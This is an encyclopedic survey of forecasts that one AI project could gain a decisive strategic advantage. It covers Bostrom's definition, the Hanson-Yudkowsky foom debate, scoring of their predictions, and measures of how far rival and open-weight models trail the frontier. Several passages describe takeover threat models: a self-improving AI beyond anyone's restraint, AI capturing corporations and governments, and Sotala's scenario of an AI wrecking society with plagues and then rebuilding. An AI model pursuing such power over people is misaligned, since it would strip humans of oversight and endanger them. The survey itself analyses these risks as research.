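# Forecasts that one AI project would gain a decisive lead, and how close its rivals have stayed

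## What a decisive lead would be and how a lead is measured

In writing on AI risk, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could take over the world. Between 2008 and 2014, several influential writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that one team might gain such a lead by being first to build a sufficiently capable AI. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019), described the version of this forecast that critics attack, in which one project builds one AI that improves itself, alone, until nobody can restrain it. The industry has so far developed differently. Several companies sell systems of similar ability, and when the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured the gap in early December 2026 for *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best model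 that anyone could download was about three months behind the best publicly available model.

### How large a lead is decisive

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes the definition in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 chapter summary for an online reading group, discusses it alongside another of Bostrom's terms, the singleton. A singleton is a single decision-making body for the whole world, strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton or choose not to.

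The term therefore refers to an ability. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, points out that its holder may be too cautious or scrupulous to use it, or may try and fail through bad luck. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, considers this definition too loose. A terrorist group might be willing to release a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few if doing so gave it control of the world. No democracy would, so the pathogen is hardly an advantage for a democracy. Pimpale requires both the ability and a plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing one's own development.

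Domination is also harder than destruction. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that it may require safety from every existing or future attack, and that the requirements change over time, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious obstacle today, because a country that can destroy its enemy's cities still cannot dictate terms if the enemy's submarines can fire back. On Pimpale's analysis, a decisive advantage has to neutralize that retaliation, for instance by destroying the rival's missiles and command posts before they can be used, or by shielding one's own population from whatever gets through.

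The nearest historical case to a decisive lead is the United States from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when it had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but Eisenhower was unwilling to accept the expected deaths, and Soviet bombers and missiles later ended the opportunity. It is doubtful that even this lead was decisive. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader objected that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

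Most leads that people talk about in AI are much smaller than a decisive one. A company can have the most customers and the highest revenue in its market and still have no power to stop a competitor from training the next model. Grace argues that all the copies of one AI could together outproduce the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because many different parties would control the copies. Control of new technologies is usually spread out in this way. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes an intermediate condition, in which the economic benefits of a lead extend it until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Deployment brings in data to learn from, profits pay for infrastructure, and the gap widens. Such a lead would be far more than market leadership, but it might still not be decisive, because the follower could have an army.

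A lead on a benchmark, which scores models on a set of test tasks, is even further from domination. To turn that lead into power over an armed state, the leader would need electricity, physical experiments and a military able to adopt an unfamiliar weapon. Critics whom Pimpale summarises expect each of these to cause delays.

Even a large national lead is not necessarily decisive. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures by a country far stronger than its opponents. A more extreme example is North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, whose few dozen to few hundred inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have repelled every attempt at contact. The island is weaker evidence than it seems, because industrial states have little to gain from it and hold back mostly because of moral objections to using force. Mateusz takes those objections into account by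 requiring victory on acceptable terms. Bostrom's definition has no such condition, so a reader who finds a decisive advantage implausible on these grounds may be rejecting a stricter idea than Bostrom's.

### Who could hold it

The "project" in these forecasts may be an AI system acting on its own goals, a company, or a state. Grace reports Bostrom's distinction between the people who work on a project and the people who control it. For example, a small laboratory might build the system and a government might seize it. If the system pursues its own goals, neither may control the result.

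Later writers have mostly written about states gaining a decisive lead. Two essays of 2024 argued to a wide audience that the United States or its allies should gain one first. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term.

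Much of the disagreement is about starting size, because a small team would need a far larger jump in productivity than a great power to win. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A country that already produced a fifth of the world's output would need only a fourfold rise to match everyone else combined. Christiano later agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he still doubted that a company could.

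Kokotajlo answers in his review that the candidates are not really separate. A corporation might capture the US government without going to war with it, through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective. By then, AI systems might already have captured the corporation.

### The frontier and the models behind it

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI system has reached at a given date. Outsiders can test only what developers release, so a public ranking shows the released frontier. Developers also have unreleased models, and Raschka cautions that they may have reached the published scores earlier in private. The research group Epoch AI's model table lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as "Unreleased", with no capability score. A comparison of release dates can therefore overstate or understate the gap between two laboratories, since both the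 leader and the follower may have more capable models that they have not released.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training, anyone can download and run. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, and unreleased systems count as closed too. "Open" means less here than it does for ordinary software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some licences also restrict use. The distinction between open and closed models matters for leads because releasing a model's weights makes its capabilities available to everyone at once, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

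### Lag and capability gap

There are two ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on the same day. Writers do not always use these terms this way. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses "gap" for a number of months.

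Raschka's figures illustrate both measures. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 368 points on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337, so the capability gap was 31 points. The lag was 93 days, because the first public closed model to match Kimi's score, Claude Fable 5.1, came out 93 days before 3 December. The same method gave a lag of 64 days when Kimi's weights were released. The lag then grew by 29 days because a lag measured to the present grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model.

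A lead measured in points can grow while the same lead measured in time stays constant. For example, a hypothetical leader scores 100 at the start of a year, gains 2 points in the first quarter, and then doubles its gain every quarter. A follower reaches each of the leader's levels three months later. The follower's delay never changes, but the gap in scores grows from 2 points at the end of the first quarter to 16 at the end of the year.

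| Months from start | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 102 | 100 | 3 months | 2 points |
| 6 | 106 | 102 | 3 months | 4 points |
| 9 | 114 | 106 | 3 months | 8 points |
| 12 | 130 | 114 | 3 months | 16 points |

The follower is still the same number of days behind, but the capability gap is eight times what it was. To keep the gap at 2 points through the last quarter, the follower would have to cut its lag to about eleven days. Kokotajlo's review compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows even though they stay three seconds apart.

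Faster progress has already made the same lag in time a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. A three-month lag is a gap of 1.5 points at the slower rate and 3.5 points at the faster one.

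The two measures don't convert reliably into each other, however. Epoch AI gives the open-weight models of early 2026 an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, but four months at 14 points a year comes to less than 5 points. Part of the mismatch may arise because the frontier moves in steps. If a single closed release lifts the frontier from 145 to 153, the lags of a later open model that scores 146 and another that scores 153 are both measured from that release. If the two open models come out on the same day, they have the same lag even though their scores differ by 7 points.

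The measured lead also depends on the choice of test. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in October 2026. Neither measure has a threshold at which a lead becomes decisive. The same 16-point gap might mean better office software or weapons that a rival cannot counter.

### What moves the frontier

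Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 used a little over a quarter as much compute and still scored higher, at about 148 against 126. Much of that difference is probably due to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute, though better training data may have contributed. The distinction between methods and compute matters to a follower because it can learn methods from others but has to buy or rent chips.

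Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People have disagreed about its length from the beginning. Pimpale says a fast takeoff would take hours to weeks and a slow one months to years, and expects today's language models to lead to a slow one because each new system needs lengthy training. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in that model is gradual, but a three-month lag would still mean a large gap in capability.

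Automated AI research means that AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the basic loop, in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, which would do the same again. A developer can also run many copies of a capable AI researcher at once, each working faster than a person. The first developer to automate would also be the first to speed up, which is why automation matters so much to forecasts of a lead. Mateusz stresses that it is uncertain how far the loop would run and under what conditions.

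### The four premises

The forecasts that one project would win combine four premises, and a stronger form of one premise can partly make up for a weaker form of another. For example, a leader that would have to keep a great many secrets during a ten-year takeoff would hardly need to keep any during a one-week takeoff.

1. Progress in AI comes in jumps, or so fast that a short head start becomes a very large difference in capability.
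2. The leader can keep its methods secret. Bostrom (2017) suggested, with question marks, a lead of a couple of years where developers share little and a few months where they share a lot.
3. An early lead compounds, so that being ahead makes the leader faster than its followers. In RAND's simulations some leads grew into extreme dominance and others faded, depending on whether the feedback passed a critical threshold.
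4. Superior AI converts into power over rivals, including rivals with armies.

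## 2008 to 2013: Hanson and Yudkowsky argue over whether one project could outrun the world

In 1965, I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the loop in which machines design ever better machines, and he expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The economics blogger Smith (2026) complains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco still centres on this sort of event. But Good's argument leaves open whether the explosion would happen inside one project while everyone else stood still, or across thousands of firms at once.

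In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could outrun the rest of the world. They debated it again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky restated his side in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects all of this in some 700 pages. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in one AI's intelligence. Both men expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but they disagreed about who would get that growth.

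Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another and plans to spend millions improving them repeatedly. It might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance.

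The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because a useful tool also takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should find a small team of self-improving AIs more plausible.

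Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. He argued that a better mouse helps a programmer a little but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design also gets better at making further improvements. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would accumulate advantages any faster than human teams with tools.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion

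Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. In the 2011 debate he estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and said that perhaps only one or two of them were important. He based his view partly on evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thought that better algorithms almost certainly accounted for most of the difference in ability. He reached a similar conclusion about computers, roughly estimating that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that one from 1996 might be enough.

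On those assumptions a small team could win. Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was itself seeking money in 2006 to build a self-improving AI. The image of "a brain in a box in a basement" came up repeatedly at Jane Street. Yudkowsky did not rule out a large agency with huge amounts of hardware, but he found that scenario harder to analyse because he expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms.

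The AI would then improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this step as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by investing the intelligence it already has. The arithmetic resembles that of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit enables the AI to find another worth k units, which leads to another worth k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 units when k is 0.9. Progress then stalls until people contribute something new. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

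The length of each round matters too. If k were slightly above 1 and each round took a year, rivals would have plenty of time to respond. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take weeks or hours and to produce something "way the hell smarter than anything else around". Such a system could quickly develop technologies that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology.

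On Yudkowsky's account, rivals would be unable to use these gains, so the lead would depend little on secrecy. He observed that the AI projects of 2008 had designs so different that he could hardly imagine two of them exchanging what they had learned. Even two AIs with the same design would have trouble if each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, because their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. An AI would have as much trouble selling a rewrite of its own code to an AI that ran on different code. Yudkowsky concluded that if projects stayed as varied as they were, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread."

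### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson started from the few occasions when a new way of living changed the pace of growth. Outcomes were very unequal in early life, where one form seems to have eliminated all the others, but much less so in farming and industry. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards, so competitors could copy whatever worked. He expected another such change. In a 2023 restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he forecast that it would come within the next few centuries and last roughly a decade. Afterwards the world economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. This growth would be explosive by ordinary standards, but the whole economy would go through it together.

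Hanson also thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its accumulated knowledge and habits, which he called its content. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans had overtaken species with millions of years' head start because humans had the better architecture. Hanson replied that if some people had better brains but were left in a forest, cut off from everyone else, ordinary humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much more to build on.

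If content matters that much, one team cannot produce enough of it alone and has to trade. Hanson expected trade to get easier. New technologies first appear in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge on a design that later seems obvious. He thought AI designs would converge too, and that commercial developers would try harder than visionaries to match standards and share sources. He expected the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to then improve one another, so that no single project could outgrow the rest.

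Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about which factors would decide whether one project could outrun the world, but disagreed about how strong each factor would be for AI. Hanson listed fifteen that affect how far the best competitor beats the others, including how much depends on a few crucial design choices, how quickly information leaks and whether early wins make later ones easier. Yudkowsky accepted all fifteen and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

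### What each side committed to

Much of the debate concerned a period that had not arrived. But each man also made claims that the following years could test.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Insights still needed | About ten, perhaps one or two important | A few large ones and a great many small ones |
| Computing power | Secondary to algorithms; an old desktop might be enough | A main source of progress, as cheaper hardware revives old methods |
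| Human knowledge | The right architecture could skip much of it | Essential, and too much for one team to recreate |
| Sharing between projects | Very hard, even between AIs of the same design | Easier as designs converge |
| Generality | An AI that did one human job well could learn many others | Broad ability comes from a vast stock of content |
| Speed | Weeks or hours, in one project | About a decade, across the economy |

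*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, is the most thorough attempt to score these claims. Its author considered only predictions on which the fifteen years since the debate had brought strong evidence, and compared how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by events. The author judged Hanson slightly ahead, but could see arguments for anything from a tie to a large Hanson win.

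The overall score is less informative than which points each man won. Yudkowsky's two clear wins, described below, were about which route to machine intelligence looked promising, and have little to do with whether one project can outrun the others. Hanson's three were about computing power and sharing, and the forecast of a lone winner depended on both.

### Computing power

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. People usually date the deep learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system built mostly from existing ideas. Its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network in about a week. According to one reply under the essay, the compute used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold over the next eight years (over thirteen doublings), while better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 (about five and a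 half halvings).

Several commenters thought this understated the importance of algorithms. One cited estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for computer vision by 0.1 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, while compute itself grew by 0.6. That range is wide enough for either man to be right about recent years. Another commenter asked whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a shipment of modern chips or from a copy of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and chose the paper. That may well be right, but researchers with the paper would still have had to buy or build a great deal of hardware, as the commenter accepted, so the example doesn't support the claim about the 1996 desktop.

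A better point in Yudkowsky's favour is that people can run a trained language model on a laptop. The essay's author replied that the models small enough for this in 2023 were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning. The author added that Yudkowsky had meant a human-level mind that learns. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI research uses so much compute because researchers are limited, and that no basic fact of computer science requires it. This defence is hard to check, because it would take much better researchers, human or artificial, to show what a small computer can do.

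One commenter argued that if hardware were decisive, whoever could spend the most on chips would control the best models. But in 2023, any technology company with the right expertise could usually find the money to come close to the best models. The commenter counted this as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. It suggests that expertise was the scarcer resource, but it also means that several companies had that expertise, which weakens the theory that one project would keep it to itself.

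### Sharing between projects

The essay favors Hanson on both of its questions about sharing. AI designs have converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so an improvement to the transformer helps with speech, images and text. Developers also routinely reuse parts of trained networks. In one method, they join a trained image model to a trained language model by training only a simple connection between them.

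The replies contested this more than anything else in the essay. One commenter was surprised that anyone would judge Hanson right on this question, because two language models cannot directly combine what they have learned. Averaging the internal numbers of two models does work, but generally only if they began training as the same model. Another commenter said that developers mostly throw the old model away and train a new one, which Yudkowsky's view would predict and Hanson's would not. Others pointed to distillation, training one model on another's outputs, which hobbyists were already using to pass abilities from GPT-4 to small open models.

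Yudkowsky was right that knowledge inside one network does not transfer neatly into another. But a rival can instead learn the method and train its own model, or copy the behaviour from the outputs. Hanson's prediction covers those routes, which Yudkowsky overlooked. Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's narrower claim about an AI that rewrites its own code in ways peculiar to itself, since no such system existed when the essay appeared.

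### Human knowledge, insights and generality

The other questions are harder to score. In 2017 Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games, as a sign that human knowledge was dispensable. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could do without much content. Language models are evidence for Hanson's view, since developers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written. Google's "PaLM 2 Technical Report" credits 18 people for the data, more than for the architecture. The reasoning models released since September 2024 also learn from their own attempts at problems, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view, but they start from the same human text.

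The essay leans towards Hanson on the number of insights, citing OpenAI head Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A commenter disagreed, saying that the main difference was more compute and that the hacks would prove unnecessary, and bet that within two to three years a very simple program would match GPT-4's performance for the same compute. Kimi K2.5 later beat GPT-4's score with about a quarter of the training compute, so the efficiency part of the bet looks right. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky defined what counts as an insight, so it is unclear whether that gain took two insights or two hundred.

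Yudkowsky did better on generality, though by less than he later claimed. In 2021 he said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position was, because systems like GPT-3 were simpler and more general than he had argued they would be. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a special brain region for it. The essay's author searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The book does contain a related claim, that an AI able to replace a person in a job such as biological research would be able to learn many other jobs, but it does not clearly predict that a simple design would be enough to build one.

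Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been more right, obviously so, about short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson about the importance of compute, massive investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. That seems about right. A company that sells its output shows its rivals what is possible and gives them something to copy.

### Hanson's misses

Hanson's worst prediction was about Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. He praised its size and scope and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky called most of it bogus, arguing that a program could repeat "Bob works as an engineer" without knowing anything about engineers. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind. He was right that AI would need vast amounts of human knowledge but wrong about how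 it would acquire that knowledge, and no leading system today uses Cyc.

Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that scanned and simulated human brains would arrive before AI. Brain emulation looks about as distant as it did in 2008. The essay counts this as only a small point for Yudkowsky, because both men said they were very uncertain about dates.

Hanson's later statements about timing were less cautious. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, compared the current boom to earlier ones, and said it was probably the wrong time to work on the risks. He had also asked a few researchers with twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time. They roughly agreed that it had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400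 years. By November 2026, one of the disputes covered in Lee and Thompson's (2026) *The five most important debates in AI right now* was whether AI would begin improving itself without human help in 2027.

Hanson extended long-run trends to predict both what the coming transition would look like and how far off AI was. Since this approach got the date wrong, there is some reason to trust it less on the speed of the transition, which affects whether one project could gain a decisive lead.

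### Whether the test has come yet

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he was forecasting a period that has not yet begun. One commenter was willing to settle a few of the questions but thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of them until much nearer the end. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the scenario as a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. That has not happened, but slow progress by human researchers is weak evidence about how fast an AI would progress once it did the research itself.

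The defence works for the forecast's speed but not for its starting conditions. In Yudkowsky's forecast, the explosion began in a project with modest hardware and a design unlike anyone else's. If one begins now, it will probably begin at a large company whose rivals use similar designs and also have huge computing resources. One company might still pull away, but not because its design was incompatible with its rivals' designs.

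In 2021 Yudkowsky said he had not expected AI to gain so much from added compute without the self-improvement he once thought necessary. He now found it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any intelligence explosion. A longer period at those levels would give rivals more time to catch up, so this change moves him closer to Hanson on whether one project could win alone, although he remains far more pessimistic about the outcome.

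Hanson's views have changed less. In the 2023 podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, he and Hanania discussed his argument that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly. The host of a later debate, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, wanted it to be the authoritative sequel to the 2008 debate and suspected that Yudkowsky had given up on debating Hanson again.

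Hanson restated his argument most compactly in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He argues that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long are all rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would coincide one time in a thousand. A reader objected that they are not independent, because an AI able to improve itself would be a broad technology that also caused a sudden jump. With the same made-up numbers, if a broad technology always caused a sudden jump, the chance would rise to one in a hundred. It would stay that low because powerful technologies are hard to keep secret.

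## 2014: Bostrom's argument that the frontrunner could win outright

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about what intelligence consists of and how easily it spreads. Bostrom (2014) tried a simpler argument in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading AI project and the next one. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader completes it before any other project has begun its own.

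Bostrom counts a takeoff as complete when a machine far exceeds the combined intelligence of present-day humanity.

| Takeoff | Length | Bostrom's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Hours, days or weeks | Two projects are highly unlikely to take off at the same time |
| Moderate | Months or years | It could easily go either way |
| Slow | Many years or decades | Several projects very probably take off in parallel |

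The lag divided by the length of the takeoff gives the share of the takeoff that the leader completes before the rival begins. If the lag is longer than the takeoff, the leader completes all of it.

| Length of takeoff | Share completed with a six-month lag | Share completed with a two-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| One week | All, with 25 weeks to spare | All, with nearly 8 weeks to spare |
| Six months | All, just as the rival starts | 33% |
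| Ten years | 5% | 1.7% |

Cutting the lag by two-thirds matters a great deal to who finishes first in a takeoff of intermediate length, but it makes no difference in a one-week takeoff and hardly any in a ten-year one.

But these are shares of time, and a project may gain most of its ability near the end. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts one year and the leader is six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The two takeoffs overlap by half a year, but the leader still finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. If the lag were two months, the follower would be a month past the crossover when the leader finished, and the outcome would be much less clear.

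### Why Bostrom expected a short takeoff

Bostrom's argument depends on a takeoff of months or less, which he supports with a schematic equation. In it, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the skilled effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Effort should rise during a takeoff, first because a promising system attracts money and researchers, and then because the system works on itself. Improvement might also get easier around human level, because the owners could buy more computers to run the AI on and the AI could read the whole internet.

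In one illustration, Bostrom puts numbers on this. Let *I* be the system's intelligence and *c* the constant effort from people outside it. At first intelligence doubles every 18 months, and the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence, so growth is *cI*. When the system's own effort equals the outside effort, which Bostrom calls the crossover, growth becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable as it was then.

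If two projects follow this curve six months apart, the follower is at about four times its crossover level when the leader reaches a thousand times its own. If the lag is two months, the follower is at about twelve times. The shorter lag cuts the leader's advantage from roughly 260-fold to 80-fold, which is still very large. Leads this large depend almost entirely on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. Bostrom offered the curve only as an illustration, and it reaches infinity at month 18, which no physical system could do.

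Critics doubted that assumption straight away. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely admiring review, collected several of their objections. Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster, which is a problem for Bostrom's argument because it relies heavily on growing effort. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI might run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence may face too. He added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess, a fair point in 2014 that applied to Bostrom's curve as well as to the wall.

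### The record of earlier races

Bostrom drew on some history for the lag, listing six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop and estimating how far the second country was behind the first in each.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
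| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that rivals typically trail the leader in a strategically important technology by a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

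The dates for the fusion bomb don't match the 36-month lag listed beside them. According to an endnote, the Soviet test of 1953 involved fusion reactions, but the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955, so the lag must run to the later test. Counting to the earlier test would give a lag of less than a year. Bostrom acknowledges that such gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

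The table shows that two determined rivals can end up years apart even with spies and published research to help them, though none of these leads, including the five-year one, ended in world domination. It is poor evidence for a typical lag, because three of the lags are four months or less, three are three years or more, and none fall in between. The short ones all come from rocketry between 1957 and 1961, so they are hardly independent. None of the six technologies could improve itself, so the table gives no information about how long a takeoff would last.

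Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer parallel to AI, because they need no new factories. For example, British government cryptographers secretly knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. Large software projects might be closer still, but Bostrom found it hard to identify clear lags for them, because developers release software in stages and competing products do different things.

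The lag before a new technology spreads to other regions has shortened over the centuries. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, whereas the video game Dance Dance Revolution spread from Japan to Europe and North America in one year. Bostrom expected surveillance and globalization to shorten these lags further but not eliminate them, because some project would always have better staff or stumble on a better idea.

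More competitors would shorten the frontrunner's expected lead, but by less than one might expect. If completion dates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of a year, the expected gap between the first two projects to finish would be about 14 months with two projects, 6 months with ten and 4 months with a hundred. Bostrom also doubted that there would be very many serious contenders.

### What could close or widen the gap

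Rivals can copy a leader's ideas, and governments can tax it, break it up or seize it. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leader and shelters those close behind. A project that falls too far behind may lose this advantage because it no longer understands what it is trying to copy. A sufficiently strong leader could also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. If the leader is itself an AI, it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. But Bostrom concedes in an endnote that an AI may be unusually easy to steal, because it fits on a portable memory device.

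Bostrom argued that even a rival that watched the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach. In the discussion under Grace's chapter summary, a reader asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the code might be specific to the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost. Those delays are real, but they seem unlikely to add up to many months for a government that has the code and enough hardware.

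Grace made a more damaging point in the same discussion, which was that progress before the crossover suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project. By definition, most of the system's improvement at that stage comes from people outside the system, and Grace assumed it comes mostly from the rest of the world. Bostrom allows for a project whose own staff contribute more than outside researchers, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did, but says this is unusual.

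Hanson also objected to the step after the crossover, for much the same reasons as in 2008. In a passage Brundage quotes, Hanson says intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it".

Christiano, whose estimate of a 10,000-fold productivity jump appears above, argued that a small group with a technological advantage normally sells or leases it, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. One reader answered that a project would only need to overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold jump would leave a billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a firm that came to dominate the economy would more likely have its assets confiscated than conquer anyone. But he agreed that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive advantage,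 especially if it took the world by surprise. The two men disagreed mainly about how likely such a change was.

*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) argues that a fast takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but may not be necessary. Sotala imagines an AI that is better at making plagues than people are at stopping them, and only moderately good at logistics. It could wreck human society and then rebuild with drone factories it had bought legally. The AI would need a modest advantage in one kind of attack and the ability to keep its own electricity running afterwards, so the length of the takeoff would matter less. But the example has no rival AI in it, and a rival a few months behind might be able to help with the defence.

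### The size of the project and whether states would notice

Bostrom thought the AI route to superintelligence might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and he did not rule out a lone hacker. A small team would have a better chance if most earlier progress had been published openly, since it would then need only the last critical idea.

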